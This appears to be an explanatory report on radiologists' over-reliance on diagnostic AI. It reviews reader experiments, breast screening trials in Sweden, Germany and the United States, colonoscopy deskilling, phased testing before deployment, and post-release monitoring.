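People who read the strong warning missed no more masses than the others when the box was right, so the warning seems to have reduced over-reliance without a drawback. But the comparison group had read that the boxes were accurate and should be used. Without a neutral group, the difference could come from that encouragement as much as from the warning. The evidence for fewer misses is also weak (p = 0.04), and it disappeared when masses became rarer, though they were still far more common than cancer is in screening.

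Buying software and then telling radiologists to ignore it would make little sense for a hospital, because a radiologist who ignored it completely would get no benefit from it. The boxes probably still helped people in these experiments because they could not ignore them completely.

### Training on the software's errors

Training should teach readers where the software tends to fail, so that they know when to distrust it. The researchers in the mammogram and aneurysm experiments did nearly the opposite by showing correct suggestions first.

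Encountering AI errors makes people more wary. In the radiography study, after only three examinations, average trust in AI on a scale from 0 to 5 fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers. But the researchers never told participants the right answers, so participants came to trust the AI less without learning when it was wrong. This would tend to make them reject good advice as well as bad.

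*Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation*, a review with illustrated cases, argues for showing readers real examples of an AI's output, including its pitfalls, which is sensible, but the review does not test the proposal. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* describes an experiment on two introductory tutorials for radiologists who use AI to assess lung nodules on CT. The researchers also compared output with and without explanations, and predicted that radiologists would use the explained recommendations more often. More use is an improvement only when the recommendations are right, so counting how often radiologists follow the AI cannot show whether they have learned anything useful.

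Practice with an AI's output may not be enough either. The radiologists in the large chest X-ray experiment had 50 practice cases and still ignored the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. Few of the measures tested so far would correct that mistake. A convincing test of training would give some radiologists feedback on a program's real errors, then compare how often they and colleagues without that feedback accepted right and wrong advice on new cases.

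### Radiologists and proxies

The evidence on written reasoning came from 101 practising radiologists, and the evidence on the patient's file and the box came from five. At least 78 of the 132 radiologists in the comparison of boxes with typical examples were still residents. The veterinary radiologists in the test of reading order were specialists doing their usual work, but they worked for one company and their patients were dogs.

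The other results come from people standing in for radiologists: hospital clinicians in the test of explanations for a biased AI, students and radiographers in the tests of heatmaps and exposure to errors, and lay people in the tests of warnings. Kunar and Watson suspect that lay people depend on software more than radiologists do, and that trainees might benefit most from a warning. A warning that makes people who have just learned what a cancer looks like less reliant on AI may have no effect on experienced radiologists.

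## Breast screening trials in routine practice

In routine screening, AI errors are much rarer than in most experiments so far, and each decision affects a real patient. Researchers have now studied the use of AI in such screening in more than a million women. In three large studies, from Sweden, Germany and the United States, radiologists found more cancers when they used AI. The older CAD programs had spread through American clinics without increasing the number of cancers found.

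### The Swedish MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial ran inside Sweden's national screening programme from April 2021 to December 2022. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report randomly assigning 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual arrangement, in which two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Sixteen radiologists read mammograms from both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read.

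The AI was Transpara, the product that the Nijmegen researchers used in their eye-tracking study. It gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read it and whether marks were available. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, published the figures for the first 39,996 women in the AI group:

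| Risk score | Radiologists | Marks available | Women | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | No | 30,464 | 6 |
| 8–9 | One | Yes | 6,351 | 30 |
| 10 | Two | Yes | 2,875 | 208 |

(The software failed to score the other 306 women.)

Radiologists switched on the marks only after reading the images, but they could see the risk score from the start. Lång and colleagues wanted to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected radiologists to make fewer false recalls when they knew an examination was low risk, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high risk. The software also flagged the riskiest 1% of examinations, and the researchers told radiologists to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false.

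Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, added the final results after two years of follow-up:

| Measure | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
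| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers per woman screened (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of those were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, but each group had three cases of low-grade DCIS, the kind least likely ever to harm a woman.

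The radiologists recalled only 39% of the women whom the software had placed in the top 1%, despite the instruction, so they were not simply obeying it. Lång and colleagues also thought that the AI had not caused harmful automation bias, because the false alarm rate had not risen. This is weak evidence because, as they note, having one reader instead of two tends to reduce false alarms, which could have hidden an increase caused by the marks. The false alarm rate also does not measure how many cancers radiologists missed because the AI had given a low score.

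### Interval cancers as a test of over-reliance

If a radiologist clears a woman with cancer because the AI rated her low risk, her cancer does not appear in the detection figures. If it grows quickly enough to cause a lump before her next screening, doctors diagnose it as an interval cancer. Counting interval cancers can therefore reveal over-reliance on the AI that counting detected cancers would miss. Interval cancers also tend to be more aggressive, so they matter more to patients than most cancers do.

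The main outcome of the MASAI trial was the interval cancer rate. The researchers would accept the AI workflow as non-inferior, meaning not unacceptably worse, if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a 12% lower rate. The confidence interval ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the workflow met this criterion, but the trial did not establish that AI prevents interval cancers. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers larger than 20 millimetres (38 against 48).

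Much of the rise in sensitivity comes from how the researchers had to calculate it, so it is less decisive than it looks. They counted 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number. Many of the extra cancers were probably ones that standard reading would have found at a later screening. Finding them early raises measured sensitivity even if it prevents no interval cancers. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so the extra cancers found at screening account for 4.6 of the 6.7 percentage points. Earlier detection may well be a benefit, but it is not evidence that radiologists relied on the AI appropriately.

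The interval cancer rate is also a crude measure of over-reliance. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* lists other causes of interval cancers, such as dense tissue that hides a tumour. According to Lång and colleagues, only about 20% to 30% of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. As in Lehman's study of CAD, the rate excludes missed cancers found only at the next screening. It is a net figure, so if the AI had prevented 20 interval cancers and caused nine, the total would have fallen by the same 11.

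### The German PRAIM study

PRAIM, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), was a larger study without random assignment. It followed 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every mammogram independently, and if either found it suspicious, they discussed it at a consensus conference with a senior colleague. The 119 radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use a viewer with an AI called Vara. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers submitted a report through that viewer.

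The AI tagged 57% of examinations as normal and left most of the others untagged. It classified about 1.5% as highly suspicious, and these had a "safety net". The radiologist read the images first, and if they reported nothing suspicious, an alert showed them the region and prompted them to reconsider.

In the AI group, the safety net applied to 3,959 examinations and the alert appeared for 2,233. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts (48%) and rejected the rest. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the second reader might have caught some of them. The veterinary radiologists who recorded their answers before seeing the AI's changed only about 5% of the answers on which they disagreed with it. Acceptance may have been higher in Germany because the alerts were rare and the AI's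 confidence in them was high.

Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. Some of the women whose alerts were rejected may have cancers that doctors will diagnose later, and the researchers plan to check for these after two to three years.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, not a significant difference. More than half of the extra cancers were DCIS, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase that chance could explain. The German results are therefore more consistent than the Swedish ones with the long-standing concern that software finds growths that would never have harmed anyone.

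### How much the German results depend on adjustment

Because radiologists chose when to use the AI, the two groups of women may have differed from the start. The researchers learned during the study that some radiologists used the AI viewer to read examinations tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. The usual software had better tools for examining suspicious cases and made it easier to share notes with colleagues who also used it. The AI group therefore had a higher proportion of healthy women than the other group.

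To correct for this, Eisemann and colleagues took account of which radiologists had read each examination and whether the AI had tagged it normal. They then gave most weight to examinations that could about equally well have ended up in either group. The correction changed the results considerably:

| Per 1,000 women | With AI, unadjusted | Without AI, unadjusted | With AI, adjusted | Without AI, adjusted |
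|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Without adjustment, radiologists recalled 16% more women when they used AI, so the conclusion that AI did not increase recalls depends on the adjustment. The adjustment is reasonable, and several other methods supported the same conclusion. In one check, the researchers replaced the AI with an imaginary intervention that could not have had any effect. The estimated effect was close to zero (0.8%), though its confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%. But they could not adjust for everything a radiologist might have noticed before choosing a viewer.

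PRAIM also offers a rare look at how radiologists respond when AI wrongly labels a woman with cancer as normal. The software analysed every mammogram, including those in the control group, so it is possible to compare the examinations it tagged normal:

| Examinations tagged normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
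| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |

At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers among these women instead of 20. Such a gap would be expected if the tag had led them to overlook some cancers, but it is barely larger than chance would plausibly produce, and these figures are unadjusted. A radiologist who noticed something doubtful may also have switched to the usual software to report it, which would have moved cancers into the control group. The similar recall rates are also hard to reconcile with the idea that the tag made radiologists careless.

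Radiologists did read the tagged examinations quickly, in a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 for those on which the AI gave no opinion. But even complete trust in the tag would have cost only the 20 cancers that radiologists found in spite of it, out of 1,679 in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations at all, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. (This counts only cancers found at screening. Any that both the AI and the radiologists missed will emerge later.)

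### General radiologists in the United States

General radiologists, not breast specialists, read about 70% of American screening mammograms. A study published in *Radiology* in July 2026 tested whether AI could narrow the gap between the two groups. *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients* (Axente, 2026), an announcement by the software's maker, DeepHealth, reports that the study covered more than 577,000 mammograms read by 95 radiologists at 109 sites. The lead researcher, Matthew McCabe, works for the company. One co-author, Christoph Lee, had earlier warned with Joann Elmore that AI could repeat the failure of CAD.

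Hall (2026) reports in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* that the 60 general radiologists found 3.76 cancers per 1,000 examinations before they had the AI and 4.99 with it. The 35 specialists found 4.76 with the AI, and their detection rate did not change significantly. The general radiologists also recalled more women with the AI, 10.4% instead of 9.06%. That is about 13 extra recalls and 1.2 extra cancers per 1,000 women, or one extra cancer for every 11 extra recalls, which is a better yield than their recalls had before the AI.

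The AI marked regions and rated how suspicious they were. If the radiologist cleared a mammogram that the AI had rated suspicious, a breast specialist reviewed it. The gain therefore came from a second human reader as well as from the software, and the published rates do not separate the two. Radiologists knew about the review, which may have changed whom they recalled. The researchers compared performance before and after the workflow began, so other changes could also have contributed. They had no data on interval cancers, so they could not tell whether general radiologists missed any cancers because the AI had not marked them.

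MASAI was still the only randomised trial of AI in mammography screening with published results in January 2026, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. In March, a Spanish team led by Esperanza Elias-Cabot published a trial of AI triage and decision support that used a paired design instead of random assignment. AI also increased detection in that trial, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). A planned British trial called EDITH will compare different AI tools at 30 sites, according to *AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload*.

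### Why the trials and the experiments can both be right

When the Nottingham readers used AI, they found far fewer of the cancers it had missed, but radiologists in these three studies found more cancers with AI. The results are compatible, mainly because cancers that the AI misses are a small part of live screening. The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the Nottingham test set, whereas only six of the first 244 cancers that radiologists found with AI in MASAI had a low-risk score. The true share of cancers with low scores is higher, since some went undetected. By the formula for aided sensitivity, sensitivity can rise overall despite a large loss on a few cancers.

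A second reader also softens the effect. Suppose two readers each catch 71% of these cancers alone and 39% with AI, like the median Nottingham reader, and their misses are independent. Without AI, at least one of them would catch 92%. If only one used AI, they would catch 82%, and if both did, 63%. Only one reader used the AI viewer for 59% of the women in PRAIM's AI group, so the other could make up for some of the errors it caused. (Real readers tend to miss the same difficult cancers, so all three figures are too high.)

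MASAI had no such protection for mammograms with low AI scores, where it would have been most useful. Only one radiologist read them, so an AI error could both mislead that radiologist and prevent a second reading. The trial's figures allow a rough estimate of the harm. If the six cancers found in low-score mammograms were 39% of those a reader could have seen, there were about 15, and two readers without AI would have found about 14. The AI workflow would then have missed eight cancers that two readers would have found among 40,000 women, although radiologists in the AI group found 41 more cancers in total than those in the control group.

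Eight extra misses would also be hard to detect among the interval cancers. With standard reading, a group of that size would have about 70, and the trial's confidence interval runs from 25 fewer to 13 more. MASAI could therefore have produced these results even if its radiologists had deferred to the AI as much as the Nottingham readers seemed to.

The trial also compared whole workflows, mostly one radiologist with AI against two without it. The difference in results therefore combines the help from the marks, the influence of the scores and the loss of the second reader. This is the right comparison for a health service deciding whether to buy the system, but it cannot show how a radiologist responds to a wrong score.

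### Data that would isolate the response to an error

To measure that response, researchers would need to run the AI on every mammogram but show its output for only a random half. They could then compare how often radiologists found cancer in women the AI had wrongly rated low risk, with and without seeing the rating. PRAIM came close to this design, but its radiologists chose whether to see the AI's output. In MASAI, the software did not analyse the control group's mammograms during the trial, though Lång and colleagues planned to store them for later software to analyse.

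Interval cancers would be more informative if radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) did this for 429 women in southern Sweden in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* Two radiologists classified each earlier mammogram as truly negative, showing minimal signs, or a clear miss, and the researchers compared these judgements with the AI's scores. In a randomised trial, the most important number would be how many clear misses had low AI scores. If there were more of them in the group whose radiologists saw the scores, over-reliance would be the most likely explanation, provided that both groups had the same number of readers.

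Recording each radiologist's opinion before the AI's output appears, as the German safety net did for suspicious cases, would let researchers count how often a radiologist dropped a correct suspicion after seeing it. They still could not count how often radiologists took a less careful first look because they expected help.

The main obstacle is the number of examinations a trial would need. In PRAIM's control group, radiologists found about 2.3 cancers in every 10,000 examinations that the AI tagged normal. A trial would need roughly 200,000 such examinations in each group to reliably detect a fall by half in that rate.

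### Detection without the AI after months of using it

A trial can also miss effects that develop slowly. Lång and colleagues warned that good results might lead radiologists to rely on AI too much over time. Eisemann and colleagues noted that their radiologists were still learning to use it. Doctors who work with AI may also become worse at working without it, an effect known as deskilling.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software for detecting polyps at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before its arrival and the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each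 centre. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. The table gives the share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma:

| Period | AI | Patients | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of 6.0 percentage points without AI was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) and remained so after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, randomised trials could exaggerate the benefit of AI. Comparing the last two rows suggests that the AI helped, but doctors using it still found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before it was introduced.

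But the last row also suggests that the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered detection with and without AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the study, and the centres filled the free places with patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors were also busier. The researchers did not record how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for polyps. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a critique for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) considers this a serious gap and thinks that differences between the patients probably remained after adjustment.

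Other details make a loss of skill less certain. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, and the drop was largest at the two centres that had started with the highest detection rates, which could reflect regression to the mean. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors would hardly change over a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. But if their skills are that stable, it is also surprising that AI could erode them so quickly. A change in attention or habit seems more plausible, and might be easier to reverse.

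In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias, a wrong decision made while using AI, from "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise a task less because a tool now does it. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular work with it switched off. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate a hypothesis, and that better studies must determine whether the effect is real. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, interprets that study's results as learning instead.

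The same problem could have affected MASAI, because its radiologists alternated between reading with and without AI. If using AI had made them worse at reading without it, the comparison with the control group would have unfairly favoured AI. There is little sign of this, since radiologists found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women in the control group, the same as the programme's rate when the researchers planned the trial. But the trial enrolled women for only 20 months, and its radiologists kept reading some mammograms without AI throughout. Radiologists who use AI for every mammogram for years would not get that practice.

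## The argument for testing with practising clinicians before deployment

Many radiologists and AI researchers want makers to test diagnostic software with practising clinicians before hospitals use it on patients. Their argument has four premises:

1. Software that advises a reader affects the patient only through the reader's decision.
2. Readers make different decisions when they use software.
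3. Nobody can reliably predict that difference from the software's accuracy or the readers' experience.
4. Students and other stand-ins can react differently from practising readers, and people can behave differently in a laboratory.

If these premises are true, a test has to include the practising clinicians who will use the software. The argument is strong against relying on the software's own score, but weaker in favour of any particular kind of test, because most tests with practising clinicians also take place in a laboratory.

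### Testing the reader and the software together

According to AuntMinnie, the radiologists Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess wrote in an editorial on the Nottingham eye-tracking study that researchers should evaluate complete diagnostic systems, not just algorithms. Pesapane argues that the unit of evaluation must be "the clinician-model pair". Five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand took a similar position in a joint statement, *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024). They warn that trusting AI too much and trusting it too little both lead to more missed disease and more false alarms.

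Testing the software alone measures the share of cancers it catches, which is only one of the three numbers in the formula for aided sensitivity. It cannot show how readers respond when the software is right or when it is wrong. In the large chest X-ray experiment, the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy.

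The AI's accuracy still matters a good deal. In that experiment, the size of the AI's error predicted its effect on radiologists better than their experience did. Pesapane goes too far in attributing the opposite results of the Nottingham study and the American study of general radiologists to the human reader rather than the algorithm. The Nottingham test set contained far more AI errors than radiologists would see in a clinic, which could explain much of the difference.

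### Laboratory results and clinical practice

A study that tests an AI tool on stand-ins for the clinicians who will use it may exaggerate a danger or miss it. False AI marks led residents to recommend many more follow-up scans for suspected aneurysms but had no such effect on neuroradiologists. A specialist department that saw only the residents' results would have overestimated the risk of unnecessary scans.

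The difference between the laboratory and the clinic is a harder problem. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes a study of 27 mammogram readers that found almost no correlation between their accuracy on a test set and their accuracy with live patients. This is weaker evidence against reader studies than it seems, partly because accuracy with live patients is hard to measure. A reader who screens 5,000 women a year sees about 25 cancers, so a sensitivity of 80% measured over one year has a standard error of eight percentage points, which can hide a real correlation. A test set may also show whether readers as a group do better with AI even if it is poor at identifying the best readers.

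Works in Progress also suggests that doctors defer to software more in clinics than in laboratories. But its example, the British experiment on cancers that CAD had missed, took place in a laboratory.

The number of cancers in a test set is a more serious concern. In his editorial on the Nijmegen study, Jeremy Wolfe called for tests at the cancer rate of ordinary screening, which he put at about 0.4%, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025). At that rate, a set as large as the Nijmegen one would probably contain one cancer or none, so a realistic reader study would need to be very large.

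A reader study is better at finding a problem than at proving a benefit, because readers who know that researchers are watching may be more careful than they would be on a busy day. That extra care could explain a good result, but if readers drop correct findings even while being watched, a hospital has good reason to worry. Early studies of computer-aided detection looked promising, but American clinics then found no more cancers with it than without it.

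### From the software alone to a randomised trial

Baptiste Vasey, a researcher at Oxford, and colleagues have suggested testing clinical AI in phases, as drug companies test new drugs. They argue that developers should study how an algorithm influences human decisions before starting a large trial, because skipping that step would expose many patients to an unknown risk, HealthExec reported. For radiology software, the phases could be:

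| Stage | What happens | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | The software analyses past cases | Low accuracy, overall or for certain kinds of disease | Any effect on readers |
| Reader study | Practising readers interpret past cases with and without it | Changed decisions when the software is right or wrong | Effects of real workload and long use |
| Silent running | The software analyses new patients' images, but readers do not see the results | Low accuracy on local patients and scanners, technical failures | Any effect on readers |
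| Small live evaluation | A few readers use it on patients under close supervision | Confusing displays, misuse, frequent overrides | Rare harms |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients' images readers interpret with it | Net effect on detection, recalls and interval cancers | Why the effect occurred |

Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon argue in *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification* that even the first stage needs more than an average score. In an example based on theirs, with invented numbers, a radiologist and an AI each find 950 of 1,000 cancers, a sensitivity of 95%. Fifty of the 1,000 are of a rare, aggressive kind. The radiologist has learned to watch for that kind and misses only one of the 50, while the AI misses 40, so the AI's mistakes are much more dangerous. When Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon tested a model for detecting collapsed lungs, it did much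 worse on patients without a chest drain. These patients haven't been treated yet, so they need the diagnosis most.

Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon want medical societies to list the dangerous subgroups for each task, so that regulators can ask for results on each one. They acknowledge that this would not reveal automation bias. But it would show which cases to include in a reader study, since what happens to those 40 patients depends on whether a radiologist using the AI would still find their cancers.

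Silent running matters because software often does worse at a new hospital. Stogiannos, Cuocolo and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising errors in AI implementation in radiology*, cite research in which performance fell by up to 24% on outside data. Brady and colleagues advise hospitals to test software on their own data before using it, and to calculate an "enhanced detection rate":

enhanced detection rate = findings that the AI caught and radiologists' reports left out / reports that include the finding

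If radiologists reported 200 blood clots and the AI correctly found ten more, the AI could help them find at most 5% more clots, and the actual gain may be much smaller. Readers in the British CAD trial achieved only a small fraction of the gain that the correct marks made possible. Silent running can also supply real local errors for a reader study.

In a small live evaluation, researchers can watch how clinicians use the software on actual patients. Vasey and colleagues published DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting this stage, in 2022. Researchers who follow it describe the users and their training, how often those users agreed with the AI, why they departed from its advice, and any errors that affected safety. But a small evaluation will contain few of the most important cases, such as cancers that the AI misses. If five women in 1,000 have cancer and the AI misses a tenth of those cancers,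 an evaluation with 2,000 women would include about one missed cancer.

A randomised trial can overturn an earlier result. *Randomised Controlled Trials in Medical AI* (2021) cites a trial in which AI was less accurate than senior consultants, although a previous study had suggested the AI was at an advantage. But even the MASAI trial, which included more than 100,000 women, could not isolate how radiologists responded to a wrong score. A reader study remains the most practical way to measure that response.

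### A reader study that could find automation bias

A suitable study of mammography software might have 20 practising readers of varied skill, some of whom had already used the product for months. They would read 200 past cases, 100 from women with cancer and 100 from healthy women. The AI would have missed 40 of the cancers and falsely marked cancer in 40 of the healthy women, and all of these would be real errors made by the version that hospitals will buy. If five women in 1,000 have cancer and the AI misses a tenth of those cancers, researchers would need about 80,000 past examinations to find 40 misses, so they would probably have to use a screening programme's archive.

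Each reader would interpret a random half of the cases with AI and the other half without it. At least four weeks later, they would read the same cases with the conditions swapped. Practice or boredom would then affect aided and unaided readings equally. The researchers would measure each reader's skill on a separate set of cases to avoid the regression to the mean that complicated the British analysis.

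Tests should also use the display that hospitals will get. The FDA notes that the timing, number, size and shape of marks can affect how clinicians perform. Brady and colleagues describe a study of lung nodule detection in which many radiologists preferred marks drawn over the image, but only a plain text display improved their performance.

The researchers would then report the results separately for cancers that the AI caught and those it missed. These invented results show why:

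| Cancers | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 that the AI caught | 85% | 90% | +5 points |
| 40 that the AI missed | 60% | 50% | −10 points |
| All 100 in the test set | 75% | 74% | −1 point |
| A clinic where the AI catches 90% | 82.5% | 86% | +3.5 points |

The AI seems slightly harmful in the test set, but the same responses would make it useful in the clinic, where it is wrong less often. A study that reported only the total would point in the wrong direction. (The last row assumes that readers would respond to each error in the same way in both settings.)

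Because sensitivity rises for one group of cancers and falls for the other, a general reluctance to recall women could not explain these results.

Twenty readers and 40 missed cancers would give 800 pairs of aided and unaided decisions. Suppose the reader goes from right to wrong with AI in 20% of the pairs and from wrong to right in 10%, a net loss of ten points. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be about 1.9 points. It would be larger because the pairs share readers and cancers, but the study would probably detect the loss even if the standard error were twice as large.

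Differences between readers would be much harder to measure. With 40 missed cancers per reader, one reader's change would have a standard error of about 8.5 points. Even if the AI affected all 20 readers equally, their measured changes might range from a 26-point loss to a 6-point gain. Researchers should therefore compare the observed spread with the spread expected by chance before concluding that AI harms some readers more than others.

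### Cost and delay

Tests like this take time, and meanwhile patients go without a tool that might help them. The radiology AI company Harrison.ai raised a similar objection in October 2025, when it asked the FDA to exempt from premarket review some software for detection, diagnosis and triage, which moves urgent cases up a radiologist's list. Under the proposal, a company with clearance for one product could have released others of the same type without a new review if it monitored them in use, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*.

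Harrison.ai's *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 American radiologists by 2033. It also estimates that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, and attributes this to regulation. But Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI products in 2025, so premarket review is unlikely to be the main reason radiologists use AI so little. Pesapane thinks the bottleneck is now implementation.

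Delay can still cost lives if the software works. Testing first is better when:

(1 − q) × h × T > q × g × t

Here q is the probability that the software helps, g is its yearly benefit if it does, and h is its yearly harm if it does not. The test takes t years. Without the test, harmful software would stay in use for T years.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that an AI finds one extra cancer per 1,000 women and a 20% chance that it makes readers miss one per 2,000. A six-month reader study is worthwhile if harmful software would otherwise stay in use for more than four years. That is quite plausible, since nine years passed between the approval of CAD and the first large study of its effects in clinics. A randomised trial that takes five years, about as long as MASAI took to produce its final results, would be worthwhile only if harmful software would otherwise stay in use for more than 40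 years.

The calculation uses invented numbers, ignores the price of the tests and assumes that the tests give the right answer. A reader study may give the wrong one, which is one reason to run a randomised trial as well. A sensible compromise would be to require the reader study before release and run the trial during a limited, provisional release. Elmore and Lee's proposal that insurers pay for AI provisionally would fit this arrangement.

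The FDA rejected Harrison.ai's petition on 1 April 2026. Carey reports that the agency said it had put every application over several years for one type of detection or diagnosis software on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of those applications came from companies that already had a similar product on the market. The RSNA pointed out that the exemption would have covered entirely new products as well as small changes to old ones.

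### Updates and monitoring after release

Makers often update their software, so a test of one version can soon be out of date. Brady and colleagues describe an update to a breast screening AI that changed the recall rate so much that users had to adjust the AI's threshold. Repeating a full reader study after every update would be impractical. Makers could instead run each new version on a fixed set of cases, and repeat the reader study only if the marks, scores or types of error changed substantially. The FDA already lets makers agree on some changes in advance through predetermined change control plans, which could specify when a new reader study was necessary. Even a clear improvement might require one, because readers may rely more on software that is usually right.

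Harrison.ai proposed monitoring as a substitute for some premarket review. Hospitals need monitoring anyway because an AI's accuracy can decline as scanners and patients change. Brady and colleagues recommend checking every product at least once a year. But one common method compares the AI's output with the radiologist's final report, and automation bias makes that comparison misleading.

Suppose an AI makes 100 errors and radiologists reject 80 of them, so monitoring records 80 disagreements. If the radiologists come to trust the AI more and reject only 40 of its next 100 errors, monitoring will record 40 disagreements, and the AI will seem to have halved its error rate. In the study where American radiologists came to reject far fewer of the blood clots that an AI flagged, the drop could likewise mean that the AI improved or that the radiologists trusted it more.

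Brady and colleagues warn about over-reliance on AI, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that users typically catch its mistakes about individual patients before finalising the report. The FDA rejected a similar claim in Harrison.ai's petition, that radiologists readily detect changes in the software's performance. The FDA noted that a radiologist looking at a suspicious mark on a screening mammogram often cannot tell whether it is right until the patient has a biopsy.

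Hall reports that Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna, recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients. That would reveal a change in the software but not in the readers. To detect a change in the readers, a hospital could ask a second radiologist to read a random sample of cases without AI, or follow patients to see who later develops disease. Few hospitals seem close to doing this. In a survey that Brady and colleagues cite, a large majority of respondents did not regularly check even the accuracy of their AI.

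### Leaving the radiologist out of some cases

If radiologists use AI poorly, a hospital could let the AI decide some cases alone. The economists who ran the chest X-ray experiment found that the best division of work gave some cases to the AI alone. In those cases the AI's output is the decision, so testing the software alone measures most of what matters.

W. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that regulators rely too much on a "human in the loop" who reviews each AI recommendation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). He told Michigan Law that clinicians are often poor at catching AI errors, partly because they lack the time to check. A viewpoint in *The Lancet* by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues calls this kind of oversight mostly symbolic, according to HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026).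 The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend human oversight, according to BMJ Future Health (2026).

The lung pathology trial supports Price to some extent, since the pathologists would have done better by accepting every suggestion. But the AI may be less accurate at other hospitals, and that comparison counts all errors equally. In the example of the rare, aggressive cancer, nobody would be there to catch the 40 cases the AI missed.

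Brady and colleagues therefore want makers to provide more evidence the more independently their software works, and a quick way to switch it off. Works in Progress adds that autonomous software has to recognise images it cannot handle, such as blurred ones, and that American malpractice insurance often excludes diagnoses that no physician has reviewed. A hospital using such software would also need to test how well radiologists read the cases it leaves to them.

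### Binding rules and official advice

The main American and European texts differ in what they ask for and in whether anyone has to comply:

| Text | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
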